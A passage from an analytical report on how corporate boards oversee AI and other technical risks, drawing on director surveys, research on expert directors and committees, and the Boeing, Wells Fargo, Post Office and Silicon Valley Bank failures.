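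Three surveys from the first half of 2026 seem to differ on how common AI is in boardrooms. OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) found that 92 per cent of directors had used AI for board work in the past six months. In Deloitte's survey, 47 per cent of public companies did not expressly support using AI in board work. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports the third, run with the Diligent Institute.

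| Survey | Who answered | Use of AI for board work | Rules for directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnBoard | 531 directors, executives and administrators, including at nonprofits | 92% of directors had used it | 63% of boards had no formal policy |
| Corporate Board Member | 104 directors of US public companies | 82% had used it | 54% had no guidance |
| Deloitte | Mostly secretaries and lawyers at 92 public companies | 71% did not know whether directors had used it for meetings | 51% had no board-specific policy or guidance |

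The results are compatible because the surveys asked different people different questions. OnBoard asked directors what they did, while Deloitte asked company staff what the company supported. A director who pastes a board paper into ChatGPT at home counts as a user in OnBoard's survey, but the company secretary answering Deloitte's may never find out. A company can also decline to expressly support AI without banning it.

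The gap depends most on whether a survey asks the directors themselves. OnBoard's sample includes nonprofits, whose directors often do administrative work and most commonly used AI for minutes. But including nonprofits explains little of the gap, since Corporate Board Member surveyed only public companies and still found that 82 per cent of directors used AI.

The surveys also suggest that boards have no clear idea where their confidential papers go. About 30 per cent of Corporate Board Member's respondents had used AI to summarize board papers. Almost half had heard of directors using public AI tools for board work, yet 96 per cent knew of no case of board materials leaving approved systems. Directors may know that a colleague uses ChatGPT but not what the colleague enters into it.

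OnBoard calls a written AI policy the "cleanest predictor" of board effectiveness in its data. Among respondents whose boards enforced an AI policy, 88 per cent said their board had become more effective over the past year, compared with 55 per cent of those whose boards had no policy. But only 32 respondents had boards that enforced a policy, and they were rating their own boards. OnBoard also acknowledges that boards that enforce a policy tend to be larger or better resourced, and its report ends by recommending its own AI product. A policy is still sensible, even if it only stops directors from putting confidential material, such as a takeover plan, into a public chatbot.

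### Can AI close the information gap?

*How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, which Jørgensen (2026) wrote with Marlen Heide for the World Economic Forum, argues that AI is beginning to narrow the information gap between boards and executives. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, and founded Competent Boards, which trains directors.

The claim is more convincing about understanding than about information. A director can ask a chatbot what an acronym means without embarrassment. A good tool can also compare this quarter's papers with last year's, flag a risk that no longer appears and suggest questions about it. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that a director at a company that makes many acquisitions has AI generate arguments against every deal. Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ told Birchall that a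 director she had known for years now asks questions they would never have asked before.

But an AI tool cannot analyse a finding that nobody has given it. The invented bank's board page reduced 14 successful test attacks to an amber score of 12. From that page, an AI tool could ask what the score was based on, and might suggest from general knowledge that the bank test for hidden instructions in emails, but it could not tell directors that 14 attacks had succeeded.

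OnBoard's product is designed to answer from the board's own minutes and documents, and to withhold anything directors lack permission to see. This protects confidential information, but it also means that its answers are mostly limited to what management has already told the board.

A board could get around the limit by giving its AI tool direct access to test results and incident logs. That could help a lot, because no part-time director could read thousands of entries. But management would have to agree to the access and could decide what the logs contained.

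Managers can use AI too. Comments in Deloitte's survey suggest that staff preparing board papers accounted for some of the reported use. Brian Stafford, who runs the board-software company Diligent, told Birchall that some executives are experimenting with digital replicas of colleagues to rehearse difficult board discussions. If executives have already practised answering the questions a director's chatbot suggests, the board may be no better off.

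Summaries add another step at which detail can be lost, though a director who would otherwise have skimmed 300 pages may learn more from a good summary. If every director reads a summary from the same tool, they may all miss the same warning. The headhunter Mark Freebairn raised a related worry with Birchall, that boards could fall into groupthink by relying too heavily on a tool few directors understand.

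So far, AI seems mostly to have saved directors time. Half of OnBoard's respondents said it had made preparing board materials more efficient, but only 7 per cent said it had strengthened risk identification and oversight. Jørgensen suggests that courts may come to judge directors on what they could have known with these tools. That would be a large change in Delaware, where liability for failed oversight depends on what directors knew and intended.

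Stafford expects AI to reduce boards' reliance on outside advisers. A chatbot could plausibly replace a general briefing on a new technology, and it has no consulting work to sell. It is a poor substitute for a review of the company's systems unless someone lets it test them.

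## Risk committees and expert directors: do they improve oversight?

A board that does not want to depend on outsiders can assign oversight of AI to a committee that has more time for it, or recruit a director who has worked in the field. Most boards that have done either did so too recently to show results. But researchers have studied the effects of similar changes that boards made for accounting, banking risk and cybersecurity.

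### Where boards put AI

Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings, reviewed what the S&P 100 companies told shareholders in 2025 and found that 54 per cent disclosed board oversight of AI (*US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Of these, 63 per cent had assigned it to a committee and 37 per cent had kept it with the full board.

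The number of boards that assign AI oversight to committees is growing quickly. Morrison (2025), in *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends*, reports that EY reviewed 80 of the Fortune 100 and found that 40 per cent had assigned AI oversight to at least one committee, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. Twenty-one per cent had assigned it to the audit committee. A chart in EY's *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures* (2025) shows that audit committees account for 44 per cent of committee oversight and no other type accounts for more than 15 per cent. These figures are consistent if 32 companies named a total of 39 committees, so some boards probably divide AI oversight among several committees. Others split it between a committee and the full board. At Visa, according to Equilar's *Tracking AI Disclosures*, the board has overall responsibility and the audit and risk committee handles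 AI-related risks.

EY reports in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) that 17 per cent of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, up from 10 per cent in 2018.

If the full board oversees AI, every director hears bad news at the same time and can weigh it against the company's plans, but the board may have only half an hour for the subject. An audit committee is also short of time, and its members usually know more about accounts than software, but it already meets auditors without management present, so it is used to checking what executives say. Risk Management Magazine's *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?* (2026) warns that an audit committee may concentrate on risk and neglect strategy. Neglecting strategy could also weaken the committee's oversight of risk, because it may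 then hear about a product only after the company has committed to it.

A risk committee, common mainly in banks, regularly hears from a chief risk officer, who has less reason than a technology executive to promote an AI system. A technology committee can offer the most time and probably the most expertise, but the people who brief it often want approval for their projects. *How Boards Can Enhance Technology Oversight to Unlock Potential* (EY, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) describes a financial company whose board formed a task force of three directors who met the chief information officer every month. After a year, it became a formal committee. A full board could not have met nearly that often, but the three directors were still hearing from the executive they oversaw.

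Boards don't always put their AI-skilled directors on the audit committee, the committee most likely to oversee AI. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026) found that 46 per cent of the S&P 500 non-executives whom ISS classes as AI-skilled sit on audit committees.

### Financial experts on audit committees

Accounting has the longest record of expert directors. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to require listed companies to disclose whether their audit committee had a financial expert, and to explain why if it did not. The SEC's definition covers accountants and people who have supervised them, including many former chief executives. Researchers can therefore compare directors who have worked as accountants with those who have only supervised them.

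A 2005 study by DeFond, Hann and Hu examined share prices around 702 appointments to audit committees, most of them made before the Act. Prices rose on average when the new member had accounting experience, but not when the member had only other financial experience. The rise also depended on the company already having fairly strong governance. These price changes show what investors expected of the new directors, not how well the directors went on to oversee the company.

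In 2009, Hoitash, Hoitash and Bedard came closer to measuring oversight by looking at which companies reported material weaknesses, which are serious faults in the controls that keep accounts accurate. Companies with more accounting and supervisory experience on the audit committee were less likely to report them. But they found this link only in reports that outside auditors had checked, not in those based on management's own assessment. Companies whose official financial expert had no accounting experience were more likely to report weaknesses, which suggests that naming someone as the financial expert does little by itself.

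Directors may also need to be able to challenge the chief executive for their expertise to improve oversight. Lisic and colleagues found in 2016 that financial expertise on the audit committee was associated with fewer internal control weaknesses when the chief executive had little power, but not when the chief executive was powerful.

None of these studies fully accounts for the possibility that better-run companies choose better committees. An experienced accountant with a reputation to protect will prefer a company whose books are in order. That company would report fewer weaknesses even if the accountant did nothing to improve oversight. Companies also often recruit experts after a scandal, which can make experts look less effective than they are.

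### Risk committees and chief risk officers in banks

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 was a harsher test of risk oversight at banks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored large American bank holding companies on how strong their risk management was. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive with high pay relative to the chief executive's, and if its risk committee met often and included someone with banking experience. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive had better share returns in the crisis.

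A cautious bank may both pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans, so these results could partly reflect the bank's general caution. Ellul and Yerramilli used each bank's earlier score to predict its later risk. This rules out the possibility that banks strengthened their controls in response to the losses being measured, but not that some banks were consistently more cautious than others.

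Minton, Taillard and Williamson reported in 2014 that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and performed worse during it. A plausible explanation is that the experts understood the risks and thought them good for shareholders, who keep the profits while others bear part of the losses. Similarly, a director who understands a powerful AI model may see its commercial value more clearly than colleagues do, and so favour releasing it early.

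### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which had a risk committee, failed on 10 March 2023. The bank served technology start-ups and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day.

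The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's banking regulator had written to the board on 31 May 2022. They said the risk committee received "limited and inconsistent reporting" and did not challenge management enough. The committee had held no private sessions with the chief risk officer, and it relied heavily on the chief executive, whose risk-taking she was supposed to check, to judge her performance. The regulators added that splitting risk reports among several committees kept the board from seeing the risks as a whole. Boards that now divide AI oversight among committees could have the same problem.

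By then the chief risk officer had left the post, on 29 April 2022 according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its April 2023 review of the failure, says that both the bank and its supervisors had decided she lacked the experience for a bank of that size. The search for a successor lasted until December. Meanwhile, a committee of senior risk officers ran the department, many of them new and "still completing baseline assessments".

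The directors did respond by more than doubling their risk committee's meetings, to 18, during this period. Meyer, who reports the increase in *Silicon Valley Bank Collapse*, concludes that directors cannot stand in for missing executives. On a measure like Ellul and Yerramilli's, the extra meetings would have raised the bank's score, though the vacancy would have lowered it.

The figures that reached the board were also misleading. The bank had broken its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it responded to a breach by changing its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits there, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*.

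A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of bonds that lose 6 per cent of their value, or $6 billion, when interest rates rise by one percentage point. It also holds $90 billion of deposits on which it pays little interest. These deposits become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, and the gain is larger the longer customers leave their money there. If the bank assumes three years, the gain is about $2.7 billion and the net loss is $3.3 billion, which exceeds a loss limit of $2 billion. If it assumes five years, the gain is $4.5 billion and the net loss is $1.5 billion, which is within the limit even though the bank's bonds and customers haven't changed.

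Silicon Valley Bank did something similar with its liquidity, its ability to pay customers who wanted their money. It repeatedly failed its own stress tests from July 2022 and then adopted less conservative assumptions. Management did not properly highlight the problem in its updates to the board until November.

A director who had run risk at a large bank might have asked why the measured risk fell even though the bank had sold no bonds. Regulators criticised the board for lacking that experience, but people with plenty of expertise missed the danger too. The chief risk officer and the consultants failed to see that the bank's programme for improving risk management wasn't working. Supervisors still rated the bank's liquidity satisfactory in August 2022, and *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, found that supervision had not kept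 up with the bank's risks. A week and a half before the collapse, 12 stock analysts rated the shares a "buy" and only one a "sell".

### Do directors with IT degrees prevent cyberattacks?

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, a conference paper, tests technical expertise on boards more directly. Its sample has 22,106 observations, one per company per year, from 3,811 American listed companies between 2010 and 2021. The researchers counted 428 cyberattacks disclosed by these companies, and classed directors as experts if they had an IT-related degree.

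Companies with a larger share of such directors had fewer attacks of three types, after adjusting for size, industry and other factors. An increase of one standard deviation in the share was associated with 6 per cent fewer phishing attacks, 5.5 per cent fewer attacks through wrongly configured systems and 7.5 per cent fewer cases of unauthorised access. The share had no significant link with malware or with the total number of attacks. The researchers think this is because these directors do more to improve employees' awareness of security than to improve technical defences.

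These percentages are for a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of experts on the board, which is only one percentage point. Adding one expert to a board of ten raises that share by about ten points, so the results imply that a single director cuts these attacks by 55 to 75 per cent. An effect that large is hard to believe when the director attends only a few meetings a year.

The small number of experts may explain it. On average, 0.1 per cent of directors had an IT degree. If a typical board has ten members and no more than one expert, about 220 of the 22,106 observations include an expert. Companies averaged about three phishing attacks per 1,000 company-years, so those 220 observations would probably include one attack or none even if the expert made no difference. The other two types of attack are about as rare. The paper also links IT-educated directors to less costly breaches,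 and to fewer later breaches at companies that add them after an attack, but those results depend on the same small group.

The researchers tried to correct for the fact that companies choose their own directors by using the supply of IT-educated directors in each company's home state. This helps only if that supply affects attacks through the board and in no other way. A state with many such directors probably also has many good security engineers, who could make local companies safer.

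Disclosed attacks are an imperfect measure as well. The SEC (2023) cites evidence that companies underreport attacks and notes that managers may hold back news that would hurt the share price. An expert who helped a company find and disclose more attacks would make its record look worse. This may partly explain why Higgs and colleagues (2016) found that companies with technology committees reported more breaches, mainly when the committee was new. Boards may instead have created the committees because their companies already had problems. The same study found that share prices fell less after a breach at companies with such committees, but this is better evidence of investors' confidence than of security.

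### The SEC and New York choose different rules

Regulators had to decide what to require of companies without having good evidence. In March 2022 the SEC proposed that companies disclose whether any director had cybersecurity expertise. Companies with such a director would have had to name the person and describe the expertise, according to JD Supra. The proposal did not define cybersecurity expertise, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC Declines to Require Identification of Cybersecurity Expertise on Board* (2023).

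Supporters wanted investors to see which boards had someone who understood the subject, and hoped that disclosure would push other boards to recruit such a person. Opponents feared that pressure, arguing that qualified people were scarce and that companies might fill a seat with someone who could contribute on only one subject. Some also worried that a director named as the expert would attract lawsuits or hackers.

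The SEC dropped the requirement from its final rule in July 2023. IR Magazine's *SEC adopts cyber-security rules without director expertise element* quotes the SEC's reasoning that managers do most of the work of designing and running good security processes, and that a board can often oversee this work well with general skills in risk and strategy. Most nonexpert directors told Lowry and colleagues something similar, but the experts in the same study disagreed. The final rule does require companies to describe the board's oversight, name any responsible committee and explain how the board or committee learns about cyber risks. That explanation could be more informative than a list of qualifications, but a company can just write that its CISO reports every quarter.

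New York's financial regulator amended its cybersecurity rule in November 2023 to require that the board as a whole, at banks, insurers and other companies it licenses, have "sufficient understanding" of cybersecurity to oversee it. An earlier draft would have required expertise, either on the board or from its advisers. The final rule also lets boards use advisers, and it does not define "sufficient", so a board might try to comply with an annual briefing.

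Still, New York regulates how boards oversee cybersecurity, while the SEC regulates only what companies disclose about it. Because the New York rule is positive law, which was missing in the SolarWinds case, directors who knowingly ignored it would probably have a weaker defence in Delaware than the SolarWinds directors did.

### One expert or a better-informed board

Companies are reporting both more AI experience among directors and more board training. EY found that 37 per cent of S&P 500 companies cited AI experience for at least one director in 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2022 (reproduced in Jenkins, 2026, *Questions for Boards on Emerging Technologies*). NACD reports that the share of companies disclosing cybersecurity education for their boards has risen from 25 per cent in 2019 to 86 per cent.

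It is not clear how many of the directors counted as AI experts have worked with AI. EY found that companies cited AI experience for 5 per cent of S&P 500 directors. Morgan Stanley, using ISS data from June 2026, puts the share of non-executives with AI skills at about a fifth. ISS must be using a much looser definition, because leaving out executives could not explain so large a gap. Sixty-two per cent of the directors ISS counts as having AI skills joined their boards in 2022 or earlier, about the same as for other non-executives, which suggests that few boards recruited them for their knowledge of today's AI. Neither count shows whether companies with these directors oversee AI better.

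Training every director has a clear advantage over relying on an expert. A board decides by majority, so an expert who thinks a system is unsafe has to persuade colleagues who may not follow the argument without training. The expert may also be absent, out of date or wrong. But a few hours of training will mostly teach directors what the terms mean, and won't give them the experience to notice that a test was too easy.

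When a board has one expert, the other directors may stop asking questions. Suppose management reports that an AI system passed its safety tests. The nonexperts look to the expert, who says nothing because the report seems sound, and the board takes the silence as approval. If the report left out a failed test, the expert couldn't have known. Asking whether the system had failed any tests might have exposed the omission, and that question required no expertise. Under the SEC's rule on audit committees, naming a financial expert does not reduce the other members' duties, but the rule can't stop them from deferring to the expert. Some of the directors Lowry and colleagues interviewed feared this would happen, though none of the studies above measured how often it does.

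A chair can reduce deference to an expert director by asking the expert to speak last. A second expert also helps, because the other directors see that specialists can disagree. Morgan Stanley found that 24 per cent of S&P 500 companies have three or more non-executive directors with AI skills, by ISS's loose definition.

A company that only buys AI would probably get more for its time and money by giving every director basic training and occasionally having its systems tested independently than by adding a specialist to the board. A company whose main product is AI has a stronger case for at least two directors with hands-on AI experience. Either board should also meet the person responsible for AI risk without the chief executive present. Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee had not met the bank's chief risk officer in this way.

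## Boards that missed a technical danger: Boeing, Wells Fargo and the Post Office

After disasters at Boeing, Wells Fargo and the British Post Office, courts, politicians or the directors themselves published details from board papers, emails and interviews. Unlike averages over hundreds of companies, these details let us work out what people inside each company knew, what the board heard, what the directors asked, and what they did after the first public warning. The danger was in software at Boeing and the Post Office, and in sales targets at Wells Fargo, but all three boards had to judge the risk from summaries that the responsible managers had written.

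### Boeing: no committee for aircraft safety

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Together the crashes killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, software Boeing had added because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled. MCAS automatically pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull up.

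Some people at Boeing had seen parts of this problem years earlier. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 an employee asked whether one failed sensor could trigger MCAS. Boeing still left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It had a financial reason to present the MAX as barely different from older 737s, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

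In a press release, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee blamed the engineers' faulty assumptions, management's lack of transparency and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The sentence it quoted to summarize the causes doesn't mention Boeing's directors.

The evidence about the directors comes mainly from a shareholder suit that the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed to proceed in September 2021. The shareholders had obtained Boeing's board papers, and at that stage the court had to read the facts in their favour. On that reading, no board committee had aircraft safety in its written remit. The audit committee oversaw risk, but mostly financial risk. The full board set aside no regular time to discuss safety and did not require managers to report on it, and employees' safety complaints never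 reached the directors. The court held that this could amount to having no reporting system for the company's most important risk.

Boeing's directors did not ask management for anything in the first week after the Lion Air crash. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, first wrote to them about the crash on 5 November. They first discussed it together on 23 November, 25 days after it happened, in an optional phone call. By then newspapers had reported that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. Muilenburg assured the board that the plane was safe, and they mostly discussed bad publicity. In February 2019, a month before the second crash, the directors considered an investigation of their own but decided to wait for the official ones to finish.

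The directors had some grounds for waiting. Accident investigators were already at work, and the FAA was letting the MAX fly while Boeing rewrote the software. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that the FAA did so despite estimating in December 2018 that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The directors could have asked how likely another crash was without knowing what had caused the first.

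David Calhoun, one of the directors, later told reporters that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the plane. The court treated these statements as false and as a sign that the directors knew what they should have done.

In April 2019 the board set up a temporary committee to review safety, and that August it set up a permanent one. To settle the suit, Boeing's side agreed to a payment of $237.5 million to the company, according to Zurn. Boeing also agreed to have at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety, and to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive. Because the case settled, the shareholders never had to prove their account at trial.

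### Wells Fargo: 230 dismissals or 2,522

Wells Fargo branch employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, sold customers accounts they did not need and opened some without permission. The fullest account of the board's role is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). Four independent directors oversaw the investigation, and their law firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents.

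These directors were partly judging themselves. One of the four, Enrique Hernandez, chaired the board's risk committee, and the report describes him challenging management several times. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) describes the report as a cautious legal document from an in-house inquiry and notes that the proxy adviser ISS had recommended voting against all four directors. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches and receives much of the blame, followed her lawyers' advice not to give an interview.

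Many people below the board at Wells Fargo knew that something was wrong. Regional managers complained that the sales targets produced accounts customers neither needed nor used. Staff called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. The share of new accounts in which customers deposited little or nothing roughly doubled, from about 10 per cent in 2005 to more than 20 per cent in 2012. Lawyers, auditors and personnel staff often dealt with complaints one at a time and missed the pattern.

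Before 2014, management's quarterly lists of top risks did not include sales practices. The audit committee's papers had mentioned sales misconduct since at least 2002, but they grouped it with embezzlement and expenses fraud, and a single audit report in those papers could run to 150 pages. In 2013 McKinsey gave the board a 402-page review that recommended managing sales risks "comprehensively" but did not describe the actual problems.

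In December 2013 the *Los Angeles Times* reported on the abuses, and by February 2014 management was rating sales practices a "high" risk. A year later it lowered the rating to "medium", citing improvements. The Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank in May 2015, and the rating returned to "high". By the bank's count, allegations had peaked at the end of 2013 and then fallen steadily, so the second "high" reflected the lawsuit and regulators' attention rather than a rise in misconduct.

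Hernandez then asked for a presentation on the lawsuit and sales practices in general. The chief executive, John Stumpf, told the people drafting it to include the number of employees dismissed. A revised draft stated that about 1 per cent of employees in the regional bank had lost their jobs over sales violations in 2013 and 2014, but the figure was removed during a call between managers and lawyers. None of the participants interviewed could remember why. According to the Wells Fargo report, the most likely explanation is that Tolstedt's risk officer called the figure unreliable, although the head of internal investigations had defended it.

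On 19 May 2015 the risk committee of Wells Fargo's board heard that the bank had dismissed 230 employees. Internal investigators had counted 2,522 dismissals and resignations over sales practices in 2013 and 2014 (1,229 and 1,293 respectively), about 11 times as many.

The figure of 230 was real, but it came from a narrower investigation. Most of the 230 employees had changed customers' phone numbers, mainly so that the bank's quality surveys wouldn't reach those customers. The investigation had looked only at people who did so 50 times in three months. Hernandez vigorously questioned that threshold, and the committee complained that the bank was taking too long to work out how much harm it had done to customers. But directors left the meeting believing there had been 200 to 300 dismissals, mostly in Southern California.

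Wells Fargo's board learned only in September 2016, from settlements with regulators and the City Attorney, that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees since 2011. But in May 2016 its audit committee had received accurate figures showing 1,327 dismissals in 2014 and 960 in 2015. These made up over 40 per cent of the eventual total, but were presented as a decline of 30 per cent.

After the May 2015 meeting the board oversaw the hiring of outside consultants and supported a larger risk department, but it was slower to insist on a change of leadership. In October Tolstedt gave the full board a presentation that directors widely thought played down the problem. Hernandez and the lead independent director told Stumpf over dinner in December that she could no longer run the branches effectively, but she stayed until the end of July 2016. The independent directors later concluded that the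 board should have pushed Stumpf harder, centralized risk management earlier, and demanded detailed plans with measures of progress when managers assured it the abuses were subsiding.

### The Post Office: how directors came to trust Horizon

The Post Office, which the British government owns, relies mainly on self-employed subpostmasters to run its branches. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. When Horizon showed that a branch should have more cash than it did, the subpostmaster had to make up the difference, and the Post Office prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Faults in Horizon caused some of these shortfalls.

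Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, leads the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry. In the first volume of his final report, published in July 2025, he estimated that about 1,000 people were convicted and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. He concluded that some senior employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". That volume mainly covers the harm to victims and their compensation, but the inquiry also published minutes, emails and testimony that show much of what the directors were told.

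The magazine *Computer Weekly* reported subpostmasters' complaints in May 2009. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a Post Office manager, wrote an internal report defending the system. He later told the inquiry that his task was to set out the reasons for confidence in it, not to weigh them against the complaints. In the report, he advised against an independent review, partly because the Post Office would have to disclose the review in court and any sign of doubt could halt its prosecutions.

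The Post Office's auditors raised concerns about Horizon with its new chair, Alice Perkins, in 2011. Her notes of the meeting describe Horizon as a real risk and include the question of whether it captured data accurately. In January 2012, after coverage in the magazine *Private Eye*, a non-executive director, Les Owen, asked for assurance that the subpostmasters' claims were unfounded. The general counsel, Susan Crichton, told the board that an internal audit had been very positive and that the Post Office had won every prosecution that relied on Horizon.

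The claim about prosecutions was wrong, because juries had acquitted some defendants. The board treated convictions as proof that Horizon worked, but even a perfect record would have been weak evidence of that. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and subpostmasters had little access to the records that might show a fault. Many pleaded guilty to a lesser charge to avoid prison.

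The Post Office brought in outside investigators, the forensic accountants Second Sight, in 2012. Their interim report of July 2013 found no system-wide problem so far but described two defects that had affected 76 branches. At the board meeting that month, Crichton waited outside while the chief executive, Paula Vennells, presented the matter. The minutes record a concern that the review could expose the company to claims of wrongful prosecution.

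The day before that meeting, Simon Clarke, a barrister working for the Post Office's outside lawyers, had written that a Fujitsu engineer used as an expert witness had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of. This failure undermined past convictions as well as future cases. Perkins and Vennells both told the inquiry that they had not seen Clarke's advice at the time.

### What Deloitte found and what the lawyers held back

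In March 2014 the law firm Linklaters told the board that there seemed to be no objective report on Horizon's reliability. The Post Office then commissioned Deloitte, which reviewed documents but did not test the system. At an April meeting the board heard encouraging early results about Horizon's controls.

Deloitte's written work that spring was more worrying. Deloitte found in the technical documents that Fujitsu could add a transaction to a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's approval, and that someone with the right access could alter stored records and replace the digital seal meant to reveal tampering. The Post Office's prosecutions depended heavily on the claim that only people in the branch could change its accounts. Deloitte had not shown that anyone had misused this access, but the Post Office could no longer safely make that claim.

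Nobody on the board seems to have connected the finding with the prosecutions. A director could easily have taken it for a technical detail about access controls in an otherwise reassuring briefing. In January 2015, before giving evidence to a committee of MPs, Vennells emailed colleagues to ask whether remote access was possible and added, "I need to say no it is not possible". She told the inquiry that she had been trying to get a clear answer, but her staff could see which answer she wanted. In August 2015 the Post Office was still publicly denying that anyone could alter a branch's accounts remotely.

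Tim Parker, who replaced Perkins as chair that October, asked the barrister Jonathan Swift to review the Post Office's handling of the complaints. Swift reported in early 2016 that Deloitte's finding mattered and recommended a full investigation of how Fujitsu staff had used their access. Parker did not give the report to the rest of the board. The general counsel, Jane MacLeod, had advised him to restrict its circulation to protect legal privilege, the rule that keeps confidential legal advice out of court. The subpostmasters then sued and, on its lawyers' advice, the Post Office stopped some of the follow-up work.

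A company can normally share a report with its own directors without giving up legal privilege. Privilege matters because a company needs candid legal advice, and a careless email can help its opponents in court. The same caution had shaped Ismay's argument against a review in 2010. In both cases, people worried about how a document might be used in court when the company most needed to know whether its software worked. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that the original version of Horizon had been "not remotely robust".

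### Missing, misunderstood or not acted on

The three boards failed in different ways, and each failed in more than one way.

| | Boeing | Wells Fargo | Post Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information missing | Safety complaints stopped below the board | Managers left out the total number of dismissals | Chair and chief executive said they had not seen Clarke's advice |
| Information not understood | Perhaps what the first crash implied about MCAS | Little sign of this | That Fujitsu could change branch accounts |
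| Reluctance to act | Board postponed its own investigation | Board did not force a change of leadership | Chair kept the 2016 review from the board |

Before the first crash, the main problem at Boeing was missing information, and the board was partly responsible because it had never set up a way to receive it. After the crash, reluctance mattered more. At Wells Fargo, managers filtered what the board saw, leaving out a figure that directors had requested, but the directors had doubts about Tolstedt long before she left. The Post Office is the best example of a board that received information without understanding it, although legal caution later kept the matter from directors who might have understood it.

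"We were not told" is also the most convenient explanation for a director to give afterwards. Emails and drafts support it at Wells Fargo, but at the Post Office it sometimes depends on what people remembered about ten years later.

### What an expert director might have changed

An expert could probably have helped most at the Post Office. Someone who had run a large computer system would have known that the supplier's engineers can often alter stored data, and would have doubted a flat denial that they could. The obvious next step was to ask Fujitsu for a log of every time its staff had changed a branch's accounts.

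A former retail banker on Wells Fargo's board might have asked what share of new accounts stayed empty, and learned that it was rising years before the newspaper story. By 2015 that question would have been less useful because the share was falling again. The directors were asking good questions by then, but they needed someone to check the answers. A private meeting between the risk committee and the head of internal investigations might have helped more than another expert on the board.

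Boeing is a harder case because its board had aviation experience. Calhoun had run General Electric's aircraft-engine business, and another director, Lawrence Kellner, had run Continental Airlines. Running an aviation business is different from safety engineering, but both men could have asked why a plane's software depended on one sensor. The board had no committee responsible for safety, so no one was assigned to ask such questions.

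Boeing later had a safety committee with extensive experience in fields such as engineering and aviation. On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The response was far quicker than in 2018. The committee met within a day and twice more in the next week, and planned for some members to join an inspection of the factory.

The accident happened because workers removed four bolts to make a repair and did not put them back. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs, and nobody recorded the work or inspected it afterwards. Zurn found that the board had heard about an inexperienced workforce and about workers wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. According to a 2023 report to the audit committee, efforts to reduce these false certifications had not yet produced meaningful improvement. An expert director might have asked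 why two years of retraining had made so little difference. But no director could have noticed four missing bolts, and Zurn considered the warnings too general to point to this accident.

Boeing's safety committee may have prevented other accidents, which would have left no trace, so the door plug failure does not show that the committee was useless.

### Hindsight and the boards nobody investigates

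Once we know that a plane crashed, the warnings before it look much clearer than they did at the time, among dozens of others. In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this effect by asking people whether a city should have paid for a precaution against flooding. Among those who did not know what happened next, 24 per cent thought the precaution was justified, while 57 per cent of those who learned that a flood had followed thought the city had been negligent not to take it.

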